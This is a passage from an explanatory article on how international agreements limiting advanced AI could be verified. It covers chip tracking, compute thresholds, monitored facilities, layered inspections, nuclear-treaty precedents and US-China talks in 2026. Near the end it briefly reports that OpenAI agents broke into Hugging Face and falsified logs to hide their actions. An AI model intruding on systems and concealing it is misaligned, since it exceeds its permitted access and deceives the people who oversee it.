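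The main attraction is that much of the evidence comes from outside the inspected country. Scher and Thiergart add that the task gets easier if export controls keep AI chips in fewer countries, because fewer governments have to cooperate. China, the main target of American export controls, is unlikely to accept them as a neutral aid to verification.

Factory records don't show what a chip computes, so Scher and Thiergart propose a separate limit on how fast chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together must constantly share updates to it. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has about 200 gigabytes of updates at every step, while the answer to a user's question is usually a few kilobytes of text. Operators could put chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer questions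 but would struggle to train a large model together.

Inspectors would have to examine the wiring but not the company's code. The limit would weaken if researchers found ways to train models with much less communication. Scher and Thiergart consider progress in distributed training one of the main difficulties for verification.

### Gathering chips into monitored buildings

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, sets out a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until people know how to do so safely. The institute thinks this might take decades. The treaty is strict because the institute considers even a 10% risk of human extinction unacceptable. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs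 above 10²⁴ operations and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier examples, the thresholds are as follows.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
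|---|---|---|
| 16, the largest unmonitored group | 18 days | 5 years |
| 20,000, the hidden home-made chips | 21 minutes | 35 hours |
| 60,000, the whole hidden stock | 7 minutes | 12 hours |

The treaty would make violations easier to prove. Inspectors who found 5,000 chips in a warehouse would not need to learn what the chips had computed, because keeping them there would already be a violation. At monitored sites, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's account of the treaty, operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not be sure of, and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. The coalition would also halt production at any chip factory it could not track. At factories it knew about, this would stop the supply of domestically made chips, which don't appear in other countries' sales records.

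The coalition would look for the existing chips through mandatory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections of suspect sites. Domestic law-enforcement agencies would share the work, so if a government were cheating, its own police would be searching for its chips. The low thresholds also make a small secret stock more useful. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing needed for a violation falls.

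The treaty proposal acknowledges that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry, risk leaking secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian control. It also says the political will for a treaty does not yet exist. Some existing models are already over the limit. The proposal estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the treaty's limit.

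### Six layers of devices and people

Baker and colleagues propose that companies that own or use large numbers of AI chips declare the chips and what they are used for. A verifier, either a government or an outside body, would then test these declarations without seeing the underlying models or code. Reporting directly to an international verifier would bypass the national regulator, but the government could still tell companies what to say.

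The authors describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check every part of a declaration.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | The chip keeps signed records of its work | Early versions exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | Needs research; full coverage requires redesigned hardware |
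| Physical sensors | Devices measure power use and other signals to estimate how much the chips computed | Needs research, trusted computers for the analysis and possibly millions of sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations to the verifier confidentially | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and compare their answers | Usable with little preparation |
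| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use for other agreements |

The chip's own records would offer the most direct evidence. They rely on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. But hardware security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Designers often can't repair flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

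Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them purely for security and add them to existing chips. Both sides would have to examine the devices, since a sensor could hide a tool for spying or sabotage. A verifier could then compare the work a company declared with the work its chips were able to do. For example, suppose a company says that 10,000 chips spent 30 days on a training run, but the verifier re-runs random segments and estimates that it needed only 24 days:

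**10,000 chips × (30 − 24) days = 60,000 chip-days unexplained**

If the chips were H100s, the missing time would allow about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the draft treaty's limit. The company might reply that faults had slowed the run, so the verifier would also need repair records and power readings. Small violations could still fall within the margin of error.

The three layers that rely on people are simpler. Published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in a given year, as assumed earlier, the chance that somebody talks that year is about 25% for the smaller group and 71% for the larger. But a government could choose a smaller and more loyal team, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of engineers such a project needs.

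The case for several layers is that a cheater has to defeat all of them. If each layer had a 30% chance of exposing a violation and the layers were independent, six would have a 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%, chance of exposing it. The three available now would have a 66% chance. But a government that restricted its project to a few dozen trusted people would weaken all three at once. If each layer's chance fell to 5%, the three together would have a 14% chance.

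### How the nuclear model exempts the strongest powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. They accept inspections under voluntary-offer agreements. In 1967 the United States offered to open its civilian plants, partly because West Germany and other industrial countries feared that inspections would put their own nuclear companies at a disadvantage. By 1989 all five had such agreements.

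Under a voluntary offer, the state lists plants that the IAEA may inspect, and the agency chooses a few. The state can withdraw plants from the list or material from safeguards. The IAEA reports only on the material at the plants it selected. It does not check whether the state's declaration is complete, because the state never promised to declare everything. The state's military stocks stay outside the system.

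No one has tested full nuclear accounting on a government as powerful as the ones an AI agreement would most need to bind. Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria were all much weaker than the countries pressing them to comply. The IAEA's last resort is to report a state to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves.

An inspectorate that caught either country cheating would have to rely on the other members to respond. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, cyberattacks, military force and, in return, no longer complying themselves. If the agreement was mainly between the United States and China, the strongest deterrent might be the threat that the other side would resume its own AI work, though carrying out that threat would end the agreement.

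### Rivals that inspect each other

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem without an international inspectorate. Under their 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences, each monitored the other with its own satellites and other intelligence, which the agreements called "national technical means". Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide from it.

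The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, added inspectors. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and bases, and each sent teams to check the other's list and watch the missiles being destroyed. American inspectors also kept watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Verification still started from national declarations, but a rival government with a strong motive to find mistakes checked them.

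Two Soviet cases show what this could catch. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the missile-defence treaty did not allow one. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, but admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty. In 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria revealed that they had SS-23s, a type of missile banned by the 1987 treaty. The Soviet Union had supplied them without telling Washington. Treaty inspections, which began in 1988, had not found the missiles because the inspections covered Soviet sites and the missiles belonged to other countries' armies.

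Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could borrow data exchange and the ban on interference from START, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues add that other countries could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, because each would want to expose the other. This would work less well if the two countries agreed to ignore each other's violations, or if one exaggerated a finding.

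Mutual inspection also depends on relations between the two governments. Inspections under New START, the last US-Russian treaty of this kind, stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. American inspectors never returned, although the US could still monitor Russian missile bases by satellite.

### One registry, three lies

A government could hide a data centre, report fewer chips than a listed site contains, or lie about what its chips are doing. The five approaches differ in which of these lies they would detect.

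| Approach | A missing site | Too few chips reported at a listed site | A false account of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| National registry and inspectors | Needs an outside lead | Inspectors can catch it by counting | Inspectors would need code or test runs |
| Chip tracking | Reveals a gap in foreign-made chips, but not those from a secret factory | Reveals the missing foreign-made chips | Needs a further check, such as limits on connections |
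| Monitored buildings | Makes the site illegal, but someone must find it | Resident inspectors would probably notice | The best access, with shutdown as a last resort |
| Six layers | People now, checks on where chips go later | People now, technical checks later | People now, technical checks later |
| Rival inspection | Satellites and intelligence, then a visit if the treaty allows one | Visiting teams can count | Weak, because rivals most want to protect this information |

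A false count is the easiest of these lies to catch if inspectors can enter without much warning, because they only have to compare the registry with the chips in front of them. A government could remove unlisted chips before a planned visit, so resident inspectors have an advantage over visiting ones.

Finding a missing site is much harder. In the example, foreign sales records could reveal that the 40,000 chips bought through intermediaries were missing, but not the 20,000 made domestically. Inspectors would still need another source to find the building.

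Lies about computing work are different because verifiers cannot do without the owner's declaration. They can count chips without the owner's figures, but to re-run part of a training job they need the code and data that the owner says it used. One way to protect those secrets is to put the verifier's computers in a secure room inside a building that the owner controls. The verifier would know that no one had tampered with the computers, and the owner would check that only the agreed result left the building. No one has yet built such a room that the United States and China would both trust.

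### Keeping national accounts

Using national accounts is cheaper than building a complete foreign system. Governments already collect customs records and license large buildings, and international inspectors could check samples of the resulting registry. Starting from nothing would require far more inspectors. The savings would shrink if the inspectors had reason to doubt a government, because they would then have to repeat more of its work.

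Governments also accept their own officials more readily than foreign ones. A national regulator can hold a company's full records and pass on only what the agreement requires, which protects national sovereignty and trade secrets. But the fewer details the regulator passes on, the more other countries have to trust it. The secure room would help protect secrets without requiring that trust, but only if engineers can build one.

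The most persuasive reason to keep national accounts is that they commit a government to a statement that others can disprove. The swipe samples from Yongbyon mattered in 1992 because North Korea had declared a single reprocessing campaign. If a government had never said how many chips it owned, finding another 60,000 would be less obviously a breach. The treaty could still limit chips directly, as the draft does by banning large groups of them outside monitored buildings, but comparing the chips found with the registry would show which ones the government had chosen to leave out.

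However, a well-kept registry can persuade people that a country is honest when inspectors have checked only what it declared. Eklund's assurance to the Security Council about Iraq in 1981 had this problem. The inspectorate could reduce it by reporting separately on declared chips and on the search for hidden ones, as the IAEA now does for nuclear material, though politicians might still quote the more reassuring finding.

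National reporting is also slow. Under the nuclear timetable, a state reports changes in its stock within 30 days of the end of the month, so a chip that moved on the first of a month might not appear in a report for about 60 days. In that time, the hidden 60,000 H100-equivalents could complete 12 training runs of 10²⁵ operations, at about five days each. Daily reports or automatic signals from chips would shorten the delay, but only for chips that the owner had listed and kept connected.

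The hardest objection to answer is that the government controls access to its territory. Iran had the IAEA remove its cameras in 2022, and North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and 2009. A government could order sensors out of its data centres or close the monitored buildings, so the objection applies to most of the alternatives too. But it could not close a chip factory abroad or stop a rival's satellites, so evidence from those sources would still be available after inspectors had left, though it would be incomplete.

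It therefore makes sense to keep national accounts as claims to test, but to start the count of foreign-made chips at the factory. Counting domestically made chips requires inspectors at the factory. Workloads have no equivalent outside record, so an agreement that regulates how AI chips are used would depend much more on the owner's declarations than one that only limits how many chips a country has.

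### What governments have agreed by late 2026

Researchers disagree less about what inspectors should do than about whether governments would allow it. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verified even at short notice, given enough political will and some access. They say most of the methods they examined need years of research, though inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals focused on facilities already under control and gave less attention to stopping untracked purchases and finding hidden chips.

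The United States and China have not agreed to any of these inspections. After their September summit in Washington, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' descriptions, which match closely except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Both governments promise an "exchange" of views, and in the quoted passages neither government mentions a registry, chip counts or inspections.

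Even the warning channel would need national reporting. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to tell each other. A government could decide not to report an incident that embarrassed it. The other country might notice an intrusion into its own computers, but an intruder can falsify the records there. Reuters reported, according to VOA, that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 falsified logs to hide their actions.

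US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a slightly wider purpose in a November speech. He said the two countries expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sharing test methods could help the two governments agree on what to measure, but it would not let either check that the other had tested a particular model or reported the result honestly.

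Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump said the next day they had agreed to create "joint guardrails" on AI, but that neither government announced what these would be or when they would apply. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, had already said that the September summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support, though he thought talks could still build some confidence.

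Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. They have also not defined a major operation or said how much a person must do. Chip counts would not help with monitoring, because the same chips could run the software whether an officer made the decision or only approved what the software had chosen.
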